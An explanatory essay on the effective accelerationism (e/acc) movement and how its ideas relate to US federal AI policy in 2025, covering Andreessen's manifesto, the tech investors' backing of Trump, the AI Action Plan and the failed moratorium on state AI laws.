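# Effective accelerationism and US government AI policy in 2025

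## What effective accelerationism was, and how its supporters came to back Trump (2022 to 2024)

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters hold that faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, is good and that governments should not restrain it. Software engineers took it up first, then well-known investors such as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2024 Andreessen and several other technology investors backed Donald Trump for president, and in 2025 Trump's administration adopted much of what e/acc supporters had argued for. It is harder to tell whether the administration got these ideas from e/acc, because competition with China, the investors' business interests and an older Republican dislike of regulation all favoured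 the same policies.

### Origins

In May 2022 four pseudonymous Twitter users published a newsletter on effective accelerationism, a new philosophy, and one of them, Beff Jezos, announced it in a tweet that he later admitted was partly a joke. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), a handful of engineers, many of them at large technology companies, had held late-night voice chats on Twitter during the pandemic. Their employers' bureaucracy frustrated them, and they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Beff Jezos recalled wanting an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". In an informal poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

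The movement grew because of an argument inside the industry. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Accelerationists called people who feared such a catastrophe "doomers", and people who wanted to slow AI "decels", short for decelerationists. Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

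On December 1, 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest, but Pirate Wires (2023), a publication sympathetic to Verdon, attacked it as doxing, the exposure of someone's identity against their wishes. Fortune (2023) noted that few people had previously known that the man behind the account had also founded Extropic, a startup developing AI hardware. The best-known opponent of slowing AI therefore had a financial stake in it, though this does not affect whether his argument is correct.

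### The argument and the objections to it

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They see life as one such arrangement of matter. Intelligence speeds up the process by helping organisms find resources, and a market economy extends it to a larger scale, because companies compete for resources and capital flows to those that prove useful. They therefore call capitalism "a form of intelligence". For them, e/acc means helping this process along, or following the "will of the universe".

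The word "exponentially" is based on a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which gives the ratio between the probability of a microscopic path and the probability of the same path run backwards. The ratio is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy produced along the path and k is Boltzmann's constant, so processes that dissipate a lot of energy are very hard to reverse. But e/acc's argument requires a much bigger claim, because the theorem does not compare a future with more AI to a future with less. Thermodynamics also does not determine how fast anything happens, which is a matter of kinetics, so it gives no particular support to speed.

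Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that what nature tends towards is good, which is an old point in ethics. A reader who commented under the *Notes* illustrated it with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. Verdon came closest to a reply in December 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He argued that consciousness is precious and that, since the options are "to grow or die", those who cherish it have a duty to spread it. He added a duty to the future people whom a larger civilization could support. This position is coherent, but it rests on valuing consciousness, and thermodynamics bears only on how to preserve and spread it. Someone who values consciousness just as much could conclude that a technology with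 some chance of ending it calls for care.

E/acc's supporters see AI as the next stage of the process. Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Critics found this the most unsettling part. Verdon was milder with Fridman. He thought humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that wholly non-biological AI would exist alongside them. He declined to give a probability that AI kills most people, because he thought the world was too chaotic for such estimates. That reasoning should also make him less confident that growth will turn out well.

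E/acc supporters see central control as the main danger. In their view, regulators rely on simple models of a system that is too complex to predict and that they see only in part. The *Notes* also draw on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, under which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, to argue that rules slow adaptation by reducing variance. Supporters also consider hierarchies fragile, because corrupting a few people at the top corrupts everything below. Verdon's example was OpenAI, whose board nearly broke up the company in November 2023 by removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days. The worst outcome he envisioned was a "government backed AI cartel", which he proposed to prevent through "separation of AI and state".

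Effective accelerationists propose competition among many AIs instead of regulation. Verdon wanted open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to stay close enough behind the leading companies' models that no one could dominate. He also expected the market to handle safety. He thought whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected customers to avoid unreliable products and independent auditors to appear because customers would want proof. The founders did not object to safety research as such. Asparouhova reported that Bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable work.

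Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but does not think competition will necessarily make AI safe. He argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. When Fridman raised this view, Verdon answered that people do the selecting by running the models that are useful to them, much as they once turned wolves into dogs.

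That answer seems right as long as people are making the choices and can see what they are choosing. Fisher's theorem concerns fitness, which in a market means commercial success, and more variance only makes that success increase faster. Buyers have good reason to avoid an AI that fails them, but much less reason to avoid one that harms strangers. Liability partly corrects this, but it depends on courts and laws, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe. When Fridman pointed out that markets suffer from poor information and bad actors, Verdon appealed to freedom of information and speech. When Fridman asked for a middle ground between stopping and going flat out, Verdon said that the market itself would be cautious. Critics never accepted the choice in those terms, and Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) attacks the slogan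 "accelerate or die".

### Nick Land, effective altruism and techno-optimism

Older accelerationism comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and may well leave humanity behind. Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit Land, in a footnote, with the idea of capitalism as intelligence. They share his view of capitalism as the driving force, but e/acc expects a flourishing civilization, while Land does not promise that the process will be good for anyone. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older tradition, dismisses e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". That is a fair description of e/acc's policy demands, but it leaves out the movement's ideas about non-biological minds.

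The name is also a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and that funded much of the early research on AI safety. The two movements disagree about both risk and money. Mother Jones quoted Beff Jezos as saying that charity is a waste because charities don't sustain themselves and grow as corporations do, and that investing in startups is better.

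Techno-optimism is the broader and much more common belief that technology and markets solve most human problems. Techno-optimists don't have to base this belief on thermodynamics or care about the future of intelligence in space, and they may still favour safety rules. E/acc is one strong form of techno-optimism, and the best-known statement of techno-optimism borrowed heavily from e/acc.

### Andreessen's manifesto

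In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16, 2023, Andreessen (2023) declared his belief in "accelerationism", which he defined as deliberately propelling technological development. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and, like the *Notes*, described the market as an evolving form of intelligence. His closing list of "patron saints" has @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord at the top and Land further down. He went further than most on AI, arguing that slowing it would cause deaths and that deaths it could have prevented were "a form of murder".

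Much of the rest was his own or came from economists. He cited Friedrich Hayek to argue against central planning and David Ricardo to argue that machines will not destroy jobs. He took William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and used it to call innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". He dropped the indifference to biology and insisted that the machine "works for us".

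Andreessen made two additions that mattered more for politics. He listed enemies, or at least enemy ideas, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle. He also wrote that America and its allies should be strong, and that military strength comes from technological strength. The *Notes* contain little like this second addition, which gave a Washington audience a reason to care. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein warned that month that Andreessen's contempt for much of society would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth".

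### The turn to Trump

Andreessen described techno-optimism as neither left nor right, and his firm officially took the same position at first. In December 2023 his partner Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would fund "techno-optimist" candidates. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees by July 2024. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign fund, which suggests that crypto was a much higher priority for the firm than AI. Fairshake spent $10 million against a single Democrat, Katie Porter, in a primary.

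On July 5, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their grievances in *The Little Tech Agenda*. "Little tech" is their term for startups, as opposed to large established companies. They wrote that regulators had used investigations and threats to hobble blockchain companies and were starting to do the same to AI. They also complained that regulators had pressed banks to drop disfavoured founders and had blocked big companies from buying startups, which is one of the main ways venture investors get paid. They objected, too, to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not sold. Like e/acc supporters, they feared cartels that big companies build with the government's help. But they also asked for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad against China and the European Union, which was not a separation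 of AI and state.

On July 16, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said (Hetzner, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*). Andreessen called the tax proposal "the final straw". On AI, they objected to the executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023, which among other things required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Andreessen said the administration was building "an OPEC of AI". He also said White House officials had told them the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had once classified nuclear physics. That story rests on the founders' word, but its picture of a state hiding knowledge to keep control of it is the part of the episode closest to e/acc thinking.

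The next day the investor David Sacks, later Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, posted a list of supporters that Fortune (2024) reproduced. It included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. Commentators use the term "tech right" for these investors and founders and the officials who later came from their circle.

The Republican Party had by then adopted a platform with the promise "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had been signalling that he would scrap the order since soon after Biden signed it, Fortune (2024) reported, so the idea predated his dinner with Andreessen and Horowitz at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. They dined in early July, just before the platform committee approved the text on July 8, and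 Andreessen himself said only that he and Horowitz had "confirmed" the policy over dinner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the pledge as a backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree, a view Republicans could hold without knowing about e/acc.

Trump's own reasoning, as Horowitz retold it, was also quite different from e/acc's, because he argued for speed while sharing at least some of the fear of AI. He said AI is "very scary", but America has to win because a world in which China wins would be very bad.

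Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the founders backed Trump because of access, not policy. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he went back to the podcast and found that they were most offended at being refused meetings. They had "attempted and failed" to meet Biden, and had asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was pursuing the crypto industry. Trump met with them for three hours. Masnick also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who was asked by an interviewer why Silicon Valley was so upset with Biden and answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." Masnick also points to the founders' silence in 2026, when Trump's administration began to restrict AI models.

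The silence is probably his best evidence, and the rest is weaker than he makes it sound. Calacanis was explaining other people's motives, and the founders had in fact met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. They wanted to see Gensler because of what he was doing to crypto, an industry in which they said they were the largest investors. Access and policy are hard to separate here because both mattered to a crypto investor's business.

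Verdon's concerns had changed less. In December 2024, a month after Trump won, the libertarian magazine Reason published an interview with him titled *Guillaume Verdon: Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?* The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to bear arms, and many of its defenders value it as a check on the government. Reason said Verdon wanted to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single company or government. He had told Fridman a year earlier that even if you like the current leaders, a centralized power structure becomes a target for whoever wants to take it over.

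## How the White House took up the accelerationist position (December 2024 to July 2025)

### The people

On December 5, 2024, a month after winning the election, Trump named David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. Sacks had founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and co-hosted *All-In*, a popular podcast on technology and politics. He did not need Senate confirmation and could not issue rules himself, so his influence depended on his access to the president and the tasks Trump's orders gave him. He was a special government employee, a part-time status that federal law limits to 130 days of work a year, and he kept his position at Craft.

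The White House gave Sacks two ethics waivers, one for crypto and one for AI, and said that he and his firm, Craft, had sold more than $200 million in crypto-related holdings. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats objected that he was still shaping markets he had money in. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments he had kept, directly or through Craft. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. His motives are hard to separate because light AI regulation suited both his stated beliefs and his firm's investments.

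Later in December, Trump chose Sriram Krishnan as senior policy adviser on AI, to work with Sacks. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the techno-optimist manifesto. This makes him the most direct personal link between the firm and the White House.

Michael Kratsios became director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. He had once worked for Peter Thiel, but he had also been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. In January 2020, more than two years before e/acc had a name, that administration warned federal agencies in draft principles not to hamper AI with needless regulation. Kratsios also described progress in national terms, telling an audience in Texas that America had grown complacent, "forgetting old dreams of building a wondrous future", and that the administration's task was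 to renew the nation (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*).

The e/acc label does not appear in Trump's January order on AI, Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris or the AI Action Plan, the main texts of these months. Vance did call himself a techno-optimist, but that was only half of how he described himself.

### The end of Biden's order

AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* says Biden's order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements. The order's best-known part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used. They also had to describe how they protected the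 model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. They did not need a licence, and the order gave the government no power to block a release. Most of the rest of the order instructed federal agencies on matters such as discrimination, labelling AI-generated content and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Counsel Stack's annotated copy of the federal AI statute, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, places the revocation at section 2(ggg) of order 14148, which cancelled 78 Biden orders and memoranda. A new Republican president would probably have cancelled many of them anyway.

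Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order, about two pages long, made it US policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", and gave national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the goals. Trump gave Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

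The reporting duty therefore ended at once, because the Commerce Department had never finished its proposed regulation to make the reports routine. Much else survived, including agencies' chief AI officers, their public inventories of AI uses, and a government pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power. Biden's separate order on building data centres, signed in his last week in office, stayed in force until July 23.

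The US AI Safety Institute survived too. The Biden administration had set it up inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models, which it did through voluntary agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship, but he kept the voluntary testing and focused it on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. Britain had made a similar change in February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

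### Vance in Paris

Vance set out the new position abroad on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings that had begun in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
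- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI policy would be "pro-worker", because AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

In the line that drew the most attention, he said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He added near the end that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

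Some of what Vance said closely resembles what Andreessen and Horowitz had written. He promised "big tech, little tech" and everyone else a level playing field. He said that the companies asking for safety rules are very often the ones that are already dominant, and that governments should ask whom such rules would benefit.

Miles Brundage answered that last point within hours in *Emergency blog post*. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously, agreed that governments should guard against capture by industry. But he pointed out that big companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks, and that company leaders kept warning even though the new administration gave them little reason to. An international scientific report with more than a hundred contributors had just described many of the same risks. Even if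 self-interest leads companies to exaggerate a danger, it can't explain why people with no product to protect see it too. Brundage welcomed Vance's promise to protect AI from theft. He was less convinced about jobs, because nobody had a plan to make AI assist workers rather than replace them.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for inclusive, safe and sustainable AI. Around 60 countries, including China, endorsed it. Britain's government told the BBC that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason. Laura Caroli reports in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to diversity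 and the environment.

The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, praised the speech as "a full-throated rejection" of European precaution, while French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that AI needs rules to move forward. But the French and US governments differed less than it seemed. Macron had designed the summit around investment and adoption, and Caroli thinks Vance clearly agreed with that shift. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the summit as a whole for neglecting risk. If France was also turning from safety to growth, e/acc is not needed to explain why the United States did.

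### The techno-optimists and the populists

A journalist had suggested that the Paris speech exposed a tension in Trump's coalition between techno-optimists and the populist right, which distrusts large technology companies and puts workers first. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* names Elon Musk and Steve Bannon as typical of the two camps. Vance replied on March 18 at the American Dynamism Summit, a conference that Andreessen Horowitz runs, calling himself "a proud member of both tribes" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*).

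He argued that globalisation had failed both groups in the same way. Companies that could hire cheap labour, abroad or through immigration, had less reason to innovate, so workers lost their jobs and engineers lost the factories where they might have learned to make better products. Tariffs and tighter borders would push companies to invest in technology at home, which would raise the value of each worker's labour. His example was the cash machine, which people in the 1970s expected to eliminate bank tellers, but tellers moved on to more interesting and better-paid work.

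The argument holds together, but the cash machine is a weak example because it takes over one task, while AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most of the tasks in many jobs. Vance seemed to share some of the worry about job losses. He recalled asking a chief executive at a Silicon Valley dinner in about 2016 what would give people purpose once their jobs were gone. The man answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming," and Vance's wife texted him that they had to leave.

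Vance also said "Marc's manifesto from a few years ago about America" had moved him. He did not say which of Andreessen's essays he meant, but he was praising "a nation of builders" at the time, which fits *It's Time to Build* (2020) at least as well as the 2023 manifesto. Either way, Vance valued technology for what it does for American workers and American power. He told the investors it was time to align their companies' interests with the country's, whereas e/acc's founders wanted AI and the state kept apart.

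### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on July 23 over the signatures of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main drafter was Dean Ball, an adviser in Kratsios's office, and the launch event's hosts included Sacks's own podcast. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, though many of them are instructions to study, convene or consider something. It has three pillars:

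- **Innovation:** fewer rules, support for open models, more AI in government and the military, research, and retraining for workers.
- **Infrastructure:** faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, a larger electric grid, and better cybersecurity.
- **International diplomacy and security:** exports of American AI to allies, tighter controls on what China can buy, and tests of the most capable models for national security risks.

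Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One sped up permits for large data centres and replaced Biden's order on the subject. Another created a programme to export "full-stack" packages of chips, models and applications. Groups of companies would propose the packages, and the Commerce Department would select among them. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Vance had complained in Paris about image generators that showed George Washington as black. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to change the model it sells to everyone.

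Business groups welcomed the plan. The White House collected their statements, which the American Presidency Project has archived. In one, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the plan for "removing roadblocks". *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported that critics saw it as a big favour to Big Tech. The critics have a good case on permits, federal land and the review of past enforcement actions, all of which the industry wanted. Their case is weaker on export controls, which cost chip companies sales.

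Some people who worry about AI's dangers liked much of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, identified six areas in which it would increase oversight and reduce risks while preserving America's lead. The group worried most about the requirement for "objective" models and a clause on withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. That clause was an early step in the fight over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

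### Four e/acc claims and what the government did

The administration took catastrophic risk more seriously than e/acc supporters tend to. The White House warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigned CAISI to test for these risks in partnership with developers. It also acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. To address this, it proposed a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack.

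The plan is even stricter on biology. It would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the White House wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Biden's order had also tied such screening to federal research funds.

The reasons were mostly military, however. The White House wanted interpretability so that the armed forces could rely on AI where lives are at stake, and it valued tests of American models partly as a preview of what adversaries would soon have. It did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of AI altogether. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticises the plan for omitting more advanced AI, which could make unexplained outputs a worse problem. The government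 took the risks more seriously than e/acc did, but its tests were voluntary, whereas Biden had required companies to report theirs.

The White House and the accelerationists agreed most closely on regulation. The White House wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", a view Andreessen shared. It asked businesses which federal rules hindered them and told agencies to find and repeal such rules. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to make sure none unduly burdened AI. But the instruction to repeal rules rested on order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which Trump had signed in January. That order applied to federal regulation in general, so the administration would have cut these rules anyway.

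The government also added controls that are hard to reconcile with e/acc, since Verdon had warned against central control of AI. The "woke AI" order has officials judge whether a model is neutral. The plan would have CAISI examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The administration also accepted controls that slowed China, though it objected to those that slowed American companies. The plan proposed new export controls on components of chip-making machines, tariffs against allies who fill the gap by selling to China, and the possible use of location-checking features in advanced chips to make sure they stay out of "countries of concern".

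E/acc's third demand was for open and decentralised AI. The White House endorsed open-source models. Its first reason, that startups can use them without depending on a single provider, was close to e/acc's. It also said they were useful to businesses whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside company, and to academics who need to examine a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. But it added that open models could become global standards and should therefore rest on "American values". It left developers to decide whether to release a model and offered mainly indirect help, such as a market where small buyers could rent computing power without a long contract.

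The government largely departed from e/acc's support for decentralisation. The Pentagon was to negotiate priority access to private computing power for a national emergency, and officials would choose which groups of companies the export programme promoted abroad. Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for a whole-of-government effort of this kind in 2024. A strict follower of e/acc might see these plans as the beginning of the cartel that Verdon feared.

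The government agreed almost completely with e/acc on the last point, energy. E/acc's founders measure a civilization by how much energy it captures. The White House wrote that AI requires "vastly greater energy generation" and that American capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China built quickly. It proposed to exempt many data centre projects from detailed environmental review, open federal land to data centres and their power plants, keep old power stations running, and connect new ones faster, including geothermal, nuclear fission and eventually fusion plants.

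The slogan was "Build, Baby, Build!", an adaptation of the older Republican "Drill, baby, drill", and Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, six months before the plan. The choice of energy sources also fits Republican politics better than the thermodynamic goal of having civilization capture as much energy as possible. The White House promised to reject "radical climate dogma" and gave priority to "dispatchable" power, which operators can turn on when they need it, without mentioning wind or solar. The thermodynamic goal alone would have given it no reason to leave them out.

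## The attempt to block state AI laws (May to December 2025)

States were passing their own AI laws, which the repeal of federal rules did not affect. In May 2025, two months before the AI Action Plan, House Republicans added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. It would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed the idea in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), so it came from the older free-market tradition at least as much as from e/acc.

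### How the moratorium would have worked

The House passed the bill on May 22. Its text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including existing laws. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on statistics, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision, which could have covered a lot of ordinary software, such as credit scoring.

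States could still enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties. They could also enforce laws that made AI easier to adopt, as long as those laws put no special requirements or fees on AI. A requirement was allowed if federal law also imposed it, or if it came from a general law that treated AI like other software doing the same job. Read literally, the text required a law to meet all of these conditions at once, so it was unclear whether a state could apply ordinary consumer protection law to AI.

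The Senate had to redesign the ban because Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, and the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps mainly non-budgetary provisions out of such bills. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. His first version would have shut states that regulate AI out of a $42 billion fund, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and a revised version applied only to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed that limit, arguing in an analysis the committee published that the wording let the government take back all $42.45 billion already promised to states and reissue it with the AI condition attached.

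Tying the ban to grants also put less pressure on the states supporters complained about most, California and New York. As rich states, they could turn down the money and keep their laws more easily than poor rural states could. Axios (2025) reported that the tactic backfired.

On June 29 Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the measure. It cut the ban to five years and listed exemptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a musician's voice. But the exemptions applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the ELVIS Act is almost entirely about AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI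 companies. The compromise would probably have failed to protect it. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text by arguing that civil rights law, product recalls and other general laws would stay in force. That argument is reasonable for general laws but doesn't apply to one as specific as the ELVIS Act.

### The 99 to 1 vote

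Blackburn dropped the deal the next evening. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell offered an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1, with Cruz voting to delete his own measure. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

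The count makes the moratorium look less popular in the Senate than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove it by voting with the Democrats, and support collapsed within hours of Blackburn abandoning the compromise. Cruz withdrew the compromise and urged colleagues to strike the provision. After that, voting to keep the moratorium would have meant defending the unpopular ten-year version in a vote that was already lost. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked as if it might survive a few hours earlier.

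Trump did little to save the moratorium. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Axios (2025) noted that he said nothing specific about the ban in public. The conservative activist Mike Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. When reporters asked for Sacks's reaction to the vote, the White House replied that Trump fully supported the Senate's bill, which no longer contained the moratorium.

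### Opposition on the right

Davis had gone on Steve Bannon's show to ask viewers to call their senators and stop an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the measure, as did the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line House Republicans. Many of these conservatives had distrusted technology companies since the pandemic, when they thought social media platforms were suppressing their speech.

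Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders on June 27. They supported the budget bill and "American AI dominance", but objected to losing state laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, so Cruz would have had difficulty dismissing her as an opponent of the president. On the Senate floor, Cruz blamed China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups", and didn't mention the Republican governors.

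The tech right at first had the support of the White House and the leaders of both chambers for the measure. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The measure had much less support among ordinary Republican legislators and state officials, who answer to voters. Sacks could influence what Trump signed but couldn't secure the votes in Congress.

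### The arguments for and against preemption

Supporters mainly argued that companies cannot follow different AI rules in fifty states. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine OpenAI complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told the Associated Press that "AI doesn't understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025). Trump later argued that the patchwork of state laws is hardest on startups, which is plausible because small firms have fewer lawyers.

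Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted state AI laws to see how large the patchwork was. He works for the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group that campaigned against preemption. State legislators introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies. Among 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, he found 33 with rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI, from only 12 states. Counting laws can understate the burden, since one strict law in a large state can change what a company does everywhere. That is a reason to override a few particular laws, but the House bill would have suspended nearly all state AI laws.

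The second argument for the ban was competition with China. Lutnick said the ban would let companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation replied that all conservatives want to beat China and "just have different prescriptions for doing so". Of the 276 laws in Hayden's study, 82 dealt with deepfakes, and deepfakes have little to do with how quickly American laboratories can build better models. The China argument is more relevant to the few state laws on frontier models.

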